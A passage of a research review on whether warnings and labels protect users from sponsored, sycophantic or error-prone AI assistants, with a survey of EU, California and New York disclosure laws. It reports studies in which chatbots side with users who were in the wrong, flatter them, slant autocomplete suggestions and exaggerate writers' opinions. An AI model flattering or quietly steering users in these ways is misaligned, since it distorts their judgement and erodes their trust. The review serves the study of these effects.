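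A buyer can also have reason to complain when the book suits her. She asked for the best book for her, and the chatbot promoted a sponsored one while appearing to answer her request. If she learns of this later, she has less reason to trust its other recommendations, including the good ones. Authors who didn't pay for promotion also lose readers to those who did, however good their books are.

If a label is meant to inform buyers rather than stop them from buying, the share who choose sponsored books is a crude measure of whether it works. A useful label would change the choices only of readers whom another book would suit better. A future trial could measure this by having readers rank the five books from neutral descriptions before the chatbot promotes one. The researchers could then compare how often the label kept readers from giving up their favorite with how often it put them off a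 sponsored book they had already ranked first.

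## Trials of warnings about flattery and built-in bias

A "Sponsored" label at least shows buyers which book to be wary of, but a flattering chatbot supports whatever its users already think. A warning about flattery therefore has to make users doubt opinions they held before the chat. Researchers have tested several such warnings, as well as warnings about writing assistants whose suggestions lean one way. These warnings described how the assistant behaves, and none disclosed a training objective or an engagement incentive.

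### How flattery affects people in a conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided against the writer in all the selected posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

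The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed the actions of some participants and disapproved of the actions of the others. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a single reply. The differences there were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

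All of these differences are between flattery and disapproval. In the live chats, people's ratings of how right they had been averaged roughly 5.2 with the flattering chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Flattery could have raised the ratings, disapproval could have lowered them, or both, depending on how people would have rated themselves without any chat. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. It was also unknown who was at fault in the live conflicts, which matters because flattery does little harm to people who were in fact right.

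In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, researchers told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less and thought less of the reply, but the label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

### Sycophantic advice that moved people away from their own view

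The results of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are more reassuring. Their standard chatbot argued more for the side each person already favored, yet talking to it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. This happened, at least weakly, in 10 of the 30 kinds of decision, and the reverse happened in only one. Where a decision had a correct answer, the chat also made people's answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

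Opposing arguments and plain facts seem to account for much of the convergence. People converged more when the chatbot presented a larger share of arguments against their side and when it stated more facts. Although its tone was flattering and its selection slanted, the chatbot still told people things they could use.

Several differences between the studies could explain why these results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. People may also find it easier to revise an investment than to accept that they treated a friend badly. In addition, Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was not instructed to take the user's side. Their more sycophantic version is a closer match, and it removed the benefit of the chat but left people no further apart than if they had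 decided alone.

Political conversations fall somewhere in between. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to judge claims on their merits, two were given milder or stronger instructions to agree, and one had no special instructions. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though the one told to judge claims on their merits was more likely to make people less confident than the one with no special instructions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed quite large differences. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues (2025) found no effect of standard chatbots on attitudes to four polarized issues, while chatbots told to be sycophantic, or the opposite,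 sometimes shifted them.

A warning could therefore do the most good when an assistant sides with someone in a personal conflict, where there is more harm to prevent. If a warning led people to ignore a mildly flattering assistant on an ordinary decision, they might lose the extra accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann found. This is a guess, because their study did not include a warning.

### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

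Ibrahim and colleagues based their trial of warnings on Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Their 2,610 participants had each been in an ambiguous dispute, for example over excluding somebody. They discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o whose system prompt told it to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no banner. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout:

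- The identity disclosure read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The shorter warning began "This chatbot is AI." Its second sentence was "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The longer warning had the same two sentences and then a third, saying that this behavior is known to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The identity disclosure had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, made it seem slightly less objective (by 0.11 standard deviations), and made people less inclined to use it again, but they did not reliably change how people judged the conflict.

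These effects are easier to judge when compared with the effect of the flattery itself. The second column of the table gives the live-chat results of Cheng and colleagues in standard deviations. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the width of the confidence intervals and assume groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Flattery instead of disapproval | Shorter warning (95% interval) | Longer warning (95% interval) |
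|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | −0.26 | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

If the results are taken at face value, the warnings offset between a third and two thirds of the extra trust that flattery creates, but only about an eighth of its effect on how much users feel they are in the right. This supports the claim that warnings change users' opinions of a chatbot more than they change its influence on them.

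The comparison is a little unfair to the warnings. Someone who ignored the flattery completely would go back to what she thought before the chat, not to what she would have thought after talking to a disapproving chatbot. If flattery accounts for only half of the 0.63, the warnings removed about a quarter of its effect, and the intervals allow for more than half. The results on making amends are even harder to interpret because flattery had only a small effect there. The shorter warning could have removed most of that effect or none of it.

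Ibrahim and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and set a rule before the experiment. They would conclude that a banner does not meaningfully reduce the chatbot's influence only if the 95% interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. An improvement means feeling less in the right or being more willing to make amends. The three banners and two outcomes give six comparisons.

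| Banner | Largest plausible improvement in feeling in the right | Largest plausible improvement in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | 0.15 (on the limit) | 0.14 (meets the rule) |
| Shorter warning | 0.19 (does not meet it) | 0.17 (does not meet it) |
| Longer warning | 0.20 (does not meet it) | 0.09 (meets the rule) |

Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet the rule, and neither warning meets it for participants' sense of being in the right. None of the six shows a reliable improvement. The trial rules out large benefits but does not show that the warnings had no useful effect.

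Every participant talked to the same sycophantic model, so the trial also can't show how the warnings would affect people's responses to good advice. Suppose a candid assistant tells a woman that she was right to leave her brother off a guest list because he had threatened another guest. A banner saying that the assistant may agree with her when she is wrong could lead her to dismiss a sound judgment. Testing this would require showing the same banners to people using a candid chatbot.

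The warnings were also mildly worded. They said that the chatbot "may agree", and none of the three banners mentioned that it had been instructed to take the user's side every time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's banner, by contrast, stated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". An intent disclosure such as "This chatbot has been told to take your side" might work better.

### Warnings that make flattery less appealing

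According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) similarly found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Labels are easy to overlook, so a longer lesson might work better.

Making a flattering chatbot less appealing could still protect people, because someone who stops using it escapes its influence. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the warnings reduced people's stated intention to return by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. Testing whether people actually return less often would take weeks, and they might switch to another assistant that flatters them as much.

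Companies would also have more reason to reduce flattery if warnings made users like it less. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering chatbot to the disapproving one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. These findings could both be true if users like about as much flattery as they already get, as Naveed and Fain's results suggest. People rated the candid version of their chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three versions, but they did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

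### Suggestions that finish the user's sentences

An assistant can also influence people while they write, through autocomplete that suggests the next few words of a sentence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested what happens when these suggestions favor one side of an issue. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about important societal questions.

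People who wrote with the biased assistant later expressed attitudes closer to its position. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it afterward reduced the shift.

Some participants read the suggestions as ordinary text. The suggestions influenced them less, which indicates that part of the effect came from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. If someone has just written a paragraph against a policy, its arguments can feel like her own even if the assistant supplied half of them. Telling her afterward that the assistant was biased does not show her which arguments she would have thought of without it. She may also want her survey answers to match what she wrote, in which case some of the shift might soon disappear.

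*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied a different risk, that an assistant misrepresents the writer to other people. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the participant's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the participant could edit. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the AI-assisted writers as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident in them. Most writers did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, but participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred them to their own 63% of the time.

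A follow-up with 669 writers tested whether warning them about the distortion would change their behavior. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the paragraph and again before choosing a version. One pop-up read, "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The pop-ups did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation, and that writers may accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. It is also possible that writers believed the warning and looked for exaggeration but couldn't see it. The 4.5-point shift is an average across thousands of readers' ratings, and a writer who already knows what she means will find it hard to notice that a phrase sounds stronger than she intended. Testing a pop-up that points to a particular phrase would help distinguish these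 explanations.

This trial measured whether people accepted the assistant's text, not whether it changed their opinions. Together with the autocomplete experiments, it suggests that a general warning has little effect when users include the assistant's words in their work.

### Why warnings might fail against flattery

Warnings about political chatbots worked much better. Orchinik and Rand cut persuasion by about half with a general warning, and nearly all their participants faced a chatbot that argued against their initial view. A flattering chatbot gives users no opposing argument to resist. People usually respond to a forewarning by thinking of objections to the message and reasons for their own view, as Petty and Cacioppo's students did. Against a flattering chatbot, this defense makes matters worse because the chatbot is already giving users reasons for their own view. They would have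 to argue against themselves. A warning about flattery is also less likely to provoke reactance, because agreement doesn't feel like a threat to their freedom to decide.

This explanation fits the pattern across studies, but the studies also differ in many other ways. Orchinik and Rand warned participants that chatbots can have motives and can be "prompted" to manipulate, while Ibrahim and colleagues used banners describing a tendency to agree. One study was about public policy and the other was about people's own conduct. The autocomplete results also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. The biased suggestions favored the same position for every writer, so they presumably contradicted some writers' views, yet warnings still didn't help. None of these trials tested the explanation directly by keeping the warning the same and randomly varying whether the chatbot agreed with the user.

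The explanation that people adopt what they write themselves has better support, because the comparison with static text tested it. But that comparison explains only why autocomplete influences people, not why warnings fail. If warnings protected people who only read the suggestions but not those who wrote with them, writing would explain the failure too.

Flattery may also feel deserved. Someone who is sure she was in the right can read "even when you are wrong" and conclude that the banner is meant for other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not ask participants whether they thought the warning applied to them. Cheng and colleagues found that people often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their experiment with labeled sources, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more influenced by its flattery.

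That last result is weak evidence for using warnings to make a chatbot look less objective, since people may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them. The warnings also reduced perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. Even if a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived objectivity doubled the effect of flattery, that reduction would remove only about a tenth of the effect. A more promising approach would be to show users a case in which flattery had misled them personally, as Sagarin and colleagues did with advertisements.

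Another possibility is that flattery works even on people who see through it. Chan and Sengupta reported this about human flattery in *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010). They explained it by dual attitudes, in which people keep a pleasant first reaction alongside the more skeptical judgment they form on reflection. A warning would then change what people say about a chatbot, but they would still enjoy its approval. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the warnings lowered trust but did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for.

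Warmth alone does not seem to be responsible, though. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people read replies in either a friendly, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their actions mattered a great deal. This doesn't refute the dual-attitudes explanation, because people may still enjoy being told in a neutral style that they were right. That explanation requires a separate first reaction to an AI's flattery, which none of these studies measured.

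A simpler explanation is that a warning doesn't give users the information they need. In Cheng and colleagues' study, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. A user who argued with her brother learns from the banner that the chatbot may be taking her side, but not how her brother saw the argument. Similarly, the informed user in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* can ignore confirming examples but still lacks the ones that would correct her. Researchers could test this explanation by asking some users to describe the conflict as the other person would, with and without a banner. If the exercise worked equally well without the banner, the missing perspective would matter more than the warning.

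Ibrahim and colleagues propose changing the chatbot itself, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a side. Such changes can work, but users may dislike them. Naveed and Fain's candid version kept to accurate answers under pressure from a user 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, but people found it the least respectful and least satisfying. Röttger and colleagues used reward models to choose AI drafts that exaggerated the writer's opinions less, which also reduced writers' acceptance of the text. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval would therefore have a reason to add a warning banner rather than reduce the flattery.

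## Trials of whether warnings reduce reliance on wrong answers

Most of the trials so far concerned opinions, quarrels or taste in books, where nobody can be sure that a person should have ignored the assistant. When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often people follow an assistant that is wrong. Trials of this kind have mostly tested behaviour warnings, such as a reminder that answers may contain mistakes, and short lessons on how chatbots work. One lesson mentioned a training objective, predicting the next piece of text, but none of the trials told people that a company had trained an assistant for approval or engagement.

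### Counting two kinds of mistake

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, the rejection of good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both:

1. The participant answers a question alone.
2. She sees the assistant's advice, which the researchers have chosen at random to be good or bad.
3. She answers again, and may change her mind.
4. The researchers set aside cases in which her first answer already matched the advice, because these can't show whether she relied on it.

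Researchers then calculate how often people followed good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. A warning should raise at least one of these rates without lowering the other, which is difficult. Suppose a user at first disagrees with an assistant on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on half of them.

| Invented example | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
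| Wrong advice followed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right final answers | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The warning cuts over-reliance by a third, but the user also rejects twice as much correct advice, so her accuracy doesn't change. If the assistant had been right 90 times and she had followed correct and wrong advice at the same rates, she would have got 76 answers right without the warning and 60 with it. If a warning lowers the rate at which users follow correct advice by *a* percentage points and wrong advice by *b*, it improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions only if the assistant is wrong more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. In this example, that threshold is half.

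Researchers often make the assistant wrong about half the time so that they have enough mistakes to study. This makes warnings look more useful than they would be with an assistant that is usually right. In one study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 cases and wrong in 13, and people ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. A warning could have prevented at most 9 mistakes there, and it could also have led people to reject some of the 33 right answers they accepted.

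Students sometimes reject correct AI suggestions even when they haven't been warned about the AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 46 they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, and in 13 they followed an incorrect one. ChatGPT may have given far more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, so these counts don't show that students were more likely to reject a correct suggestion than to follow an incorrect one.

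### Disclaimers

Bo and colleagues asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. The advice came from GPT-4o. One group saw a disclaimer with every answer, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a second group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had been less certain to choose. A third group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out its answer for themselves.

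| Shown with the advice on logic questions | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 44% | 55% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% | 60.5% |

The disclaimer did best, and it was the only one of the three interventions that didn't make people follow good advice less often. The researchers summarized the results by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = .04). But the ratio can mislead, because in the invented example it rises from 1.33 to 1.5 although the user is no more accurate.

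The simple average also favors the disclaimer, but the evidence is weak. Everyone answered the same two logic questions, the significant result was one of 36 comparisons, and the disclaimer did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate. The benefit also nearly disappeared with the jars. If moving more than halfway toward the advice counts as following it, the disclaimer lowered the rate of following good advice from 80% to 74% and the rate of following bad advice from 61% to 53%.

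People were poor at recognizing when they needed to be careful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat with this, because people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a reminder that appears with every answer.

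*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested a disclaimer similar to the one on ChatGPT. Its 508 participants, all German adults, saw a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

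The researchers decided in advance to disregard effects smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The disclaimer's estimated effect on trust was about 0.14, similar to the fall in trust that Ibrahim and colleagues found with their warnings about flattery, so the two trials may not disagree. Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question testing whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources. Excluding them did not make the effect significant.

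This experiment measured trust, not over-reliance, because participants had no decision to make and the chatbot's information was correct. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, those who read that the same information came from a human scientist trusted the source about half a standard deviation more than those who read that it came from a chatbot. The stated source therefore seems to have mattered more to people than a general remark about data quality.

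### Short lessons on how chatbots work

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 19 Estonian high school students read a text that took about four minutes. It explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. Another 17 students read only a general introduction.

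The students then tried eight maths puzzles, each shown with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer or choose one of four others. Unlike the participants in Bo and colleagues' study, they did not have to answer alone first.

| Students' decisions | General introduction | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
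| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejecting right answers was statistically significant. The paper's title is too definite about over-reliance. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson could have reduced it considerably. The increase in rejecting right answers is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points. If the point estimates are right, the lesson would improve students' decisions only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 70% of the time.

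Rejecting a wrong answer also did students little good unless they could solve the puzzle, and the lesson did not make them better at maths, though it may have given them a reason to doubt ChatGPT. They rejected 69 wrong answers but then found the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The average student solved about three and a half of the eight puzzles, fewer than the four they would have solved by accepting every answer ChatGPT proposed.

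Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, Chiang and Yin (2021) and Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which short texts reduced over-reliance on AI predictions. Chiang and Yin's text warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which gave them some idea of when to doubt it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson helped students better regulate their use of a language model in a science task.

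A lesson can also improve the advice itself. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations in which users' mistakes carried over into the assistant's advice. For example, a user might enter a wrong ranking and get a similar one back. This lowered the quality of the advice and of the users' final work. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the assistant less likely to mirror their wrong rankings, but their errors still affected its answers. Users can benefit in this way without having to resist the assistant, and a banner about flattery could help by suggesting that they ask for an answer before giving their own.

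### Telling people what a chatbot's motives are

An older experiment shows that a description can easily change what people think of a chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had everyone talk to the same mental health support chatbot. They told some people that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives and others that it had no motives.

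Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that most people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it. People who perceived a caring motive also rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This may partly be because people inclined to trust chatbots are more likely both to believe in a caring motive and to give high ratings.

The statements about motives were invented for the experiment and didn't describe how anyone had trained or instructed the chatbot. The result suggests that a company could raise trust by describing its assistant's aims flatteringly, whether or not the description is accurate. But the ratings don't show whether anyone followed bad advice.

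Later trials, such as those by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Ibrahim and colleagues, fill part of this gap. They use true statements and measure how much the chatbot influences users as well as what users think of it.

### Giving people a way to check

A warning that an answer may be wrong leaves the user to check it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in way of checking would help. Their 477 participants were told they were trying out a new AI health assistant, and each sent it one question from a list. The assistant always replied with false information, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One example was the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

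The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions:

- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before going on

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The icon, a behaviour warning, was not enough to counter this. Credibility fell only among people who clicked a button to check, which nearly half of those given the option did.

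The people who chose to click may have already been more suspicious, so comparing them with everyone else may exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory button was meant to remove that choice, and comparing everyone assigned to it with everyone who had no button would give a fairer estimate. The experiment also can't show whether checking helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because the assistant never gave a correct answer. It measured only whether people found the claims credible, not whether they would have acted on them.

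People differ greatly in how much they check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about three of them. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. 82 people consulted an ordinary website on all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, so the people who most need an optional checking tool may be the least likely to use it.

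Checking ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI source did. This probably understates the value of checking in general, because the researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict and gave the chatbot wrong answers that are common in search results.

Their results also resemble the invented example. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, with no detectable difference in their overall accuracy. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot agreed with it less often whether it was right or wrong, though the difference was slightly larger when it was wrong. These are correlations, but they suggest that a notice that only lowered trust would not have made this group more accurate.

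A warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and praised the question, roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. That estimate is imprecise, and the warm version did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot answered wrongly.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to change the task to make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such changes, which they called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Examples include asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, delaying the advice, and leaving out the direct recommendation.

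Bo and colleagues point out that their participants had all done this kind of thinking already, because they answered every question alone first. Their trial therefore can't show how much answering first helps. It also measured the disclaimer's effect only in people who had already committed to an answer. The same disclaimer might do less for people who ask an assistant before thinking about the question, because they have no answer to fall back on.

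Hiding the model's final answer forced people to think even harder, and it changed their behavior much more than the disclaimer did. In the jar task, people with ordinary advice moved at least slightly toward 91% of the good suggestions and 85% of the bad ones. When they had to calculate the model's estimate themselves, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. This reduced their use of bad advice only slightly more than their use of good advice. They also spent much longer on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

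Answering before consulting an AI doesn't guarantee that people keep thinking for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed their judgments with an AI and then judged new items without help. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%. They may have come to depend on the AI, though growing tired of the task could also have contributed.

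How the assistant helps may matter as much as when it helps. According to a summary of this research quoted by MIT News, AI that gives direct answers is more likely to foster reliance, while AI that asks questions is better at getting people to learn. But questions take time, and someone who only wants a train time doesn't need them. Forcing people to think makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences and they know enough to catch it.

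### Whether explanations increase reliance

Disclosure could make matters worse if understanding a system led people to rely on it more. Some evidence supports this for explanations of particular answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. A chatbot can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, but users can check the answer against a source.

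Evidence that lowers people's trust in a chatbot may not change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows which claims in a chatbot's answer about scientific papers have supporting evidence. With the tool, 26 people trusted the chatbot less (by 0.44 standard deviations), but they did not rely on it significantly less. A study this small could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

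Explaining how a system works is closer to disclosing its training objective than a warning is. Much of the evidence compares people who already know different amounts about AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom decided whether an imaginary city should approve a flood-risk budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts, and 54 to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI followed the assistant more often, although they considered it less competent.

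The invented city's budget had no correct answer, so this doesn't mean that they made more mistakes. *The Decision to Verify*, by the same researchers, used questions with known answers. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do reliably worse when it was right. Puppart and Aru also cite a study of treatment choices in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to follow an AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar".

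Self-rated knowledge may partly measure confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which users who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. People who think they can spot a chatbot's errors may check its answers less carefully.

The flood experiment also tested two features that a notice might warn about. For some people the assistant explained its arguments in terms of their job or hobbies, and for some it was warm and full of praise. Neither feature detectably changed how many people followed the assistant, and the plain, neutral version lowered confidence in the experts the most. A notice saying "this answer has been tailored to you" would therefore have warned people about a feature that did not detectably increase the assistant's influence, and might have made an untailored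 answer look safer than it was.

Puppart and Aru ran the only experiment here that explained to participants how ChatGPT works. The students ended up rejecting more of its correct answers, so there is no sign that the explanation increased their reliance. But they were also given examples of mistakes and advice on careful use. A statement of the training objective alone might increase reliance, because it can sound like a recommendation. Researchers could test this by showing such a statement to half of the participants in an experiment like Bo and colleagues' and comparing how much good and bad advice each half followed.

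## What users of deployed assistants are told, and what they notice

Outside a trial, what users learn about an assistant depends on which notices the law requires and what the developer chooses to publish. Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. Advertising law covers the disclosure of sponsors, and none of the laws below requires a company to tell users the assistant's training objective.

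### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people know, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. They are exempt if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission asks companies to read the exemption narrowly and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission expects the notice to help people calibrate their trust, although an identity disclosure made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial.

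The same article requires businesses to tell people when they use an emotion recognition system on them. The Commission adds that this notice need not mention the system's purpose. A shop could therefore tell customers that its assistant reads emotions from their voices without telling them that it does so to time its sales pitch.

Another part of the AI Act, Annex XI, requires developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, "what the model is designed to optimise for". They have to give this document to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if it asks, but they don't have to show it to users.

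The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must always disclose this to users they know are minors, and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law firm Skadden points out in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the law gives no guidance on how to apply the reasonable-person test. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so cautious companies may show the notice to everyone.

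According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required the reminders for all users. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. This second rule, which is not in the final law, would have limited how companies could act on their incentive to increase engagement, but would not have required them to disclose that incentive.

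New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for adults as well as minors, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that.

The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes closest to requiring an intent disclosure. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the EU have had to carry a label that identifies them as such and names the sponsor and, where relevant, the election or proposed law they concern. The regulation covers messages spread by any means to influence a vote or legislation, so it could plausibly cover a campaign's chatbot, though how its rules would apply to a conversation that differs for every user is less clear. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with it. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers responded similarly, though less drastically, when they turned down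 payments they would have had to disclose.

| Law, and when it took effect | Identity | Sponsor | Intent to persuade | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI (August 2025) | No | No | No | To the regulator on request, not to users |
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | If users would be misled, and always for known minors | No | No | No |
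| New York, AI companions (November 2025) | Yes, repeatedly | No | No | No |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 (October 2025) | No | Yes, for political advertisements | In part, through the label | No |

### What companies say they optimize for

Some developers publish their aims voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and it hopes satisfied users will subscribe. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) adds, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

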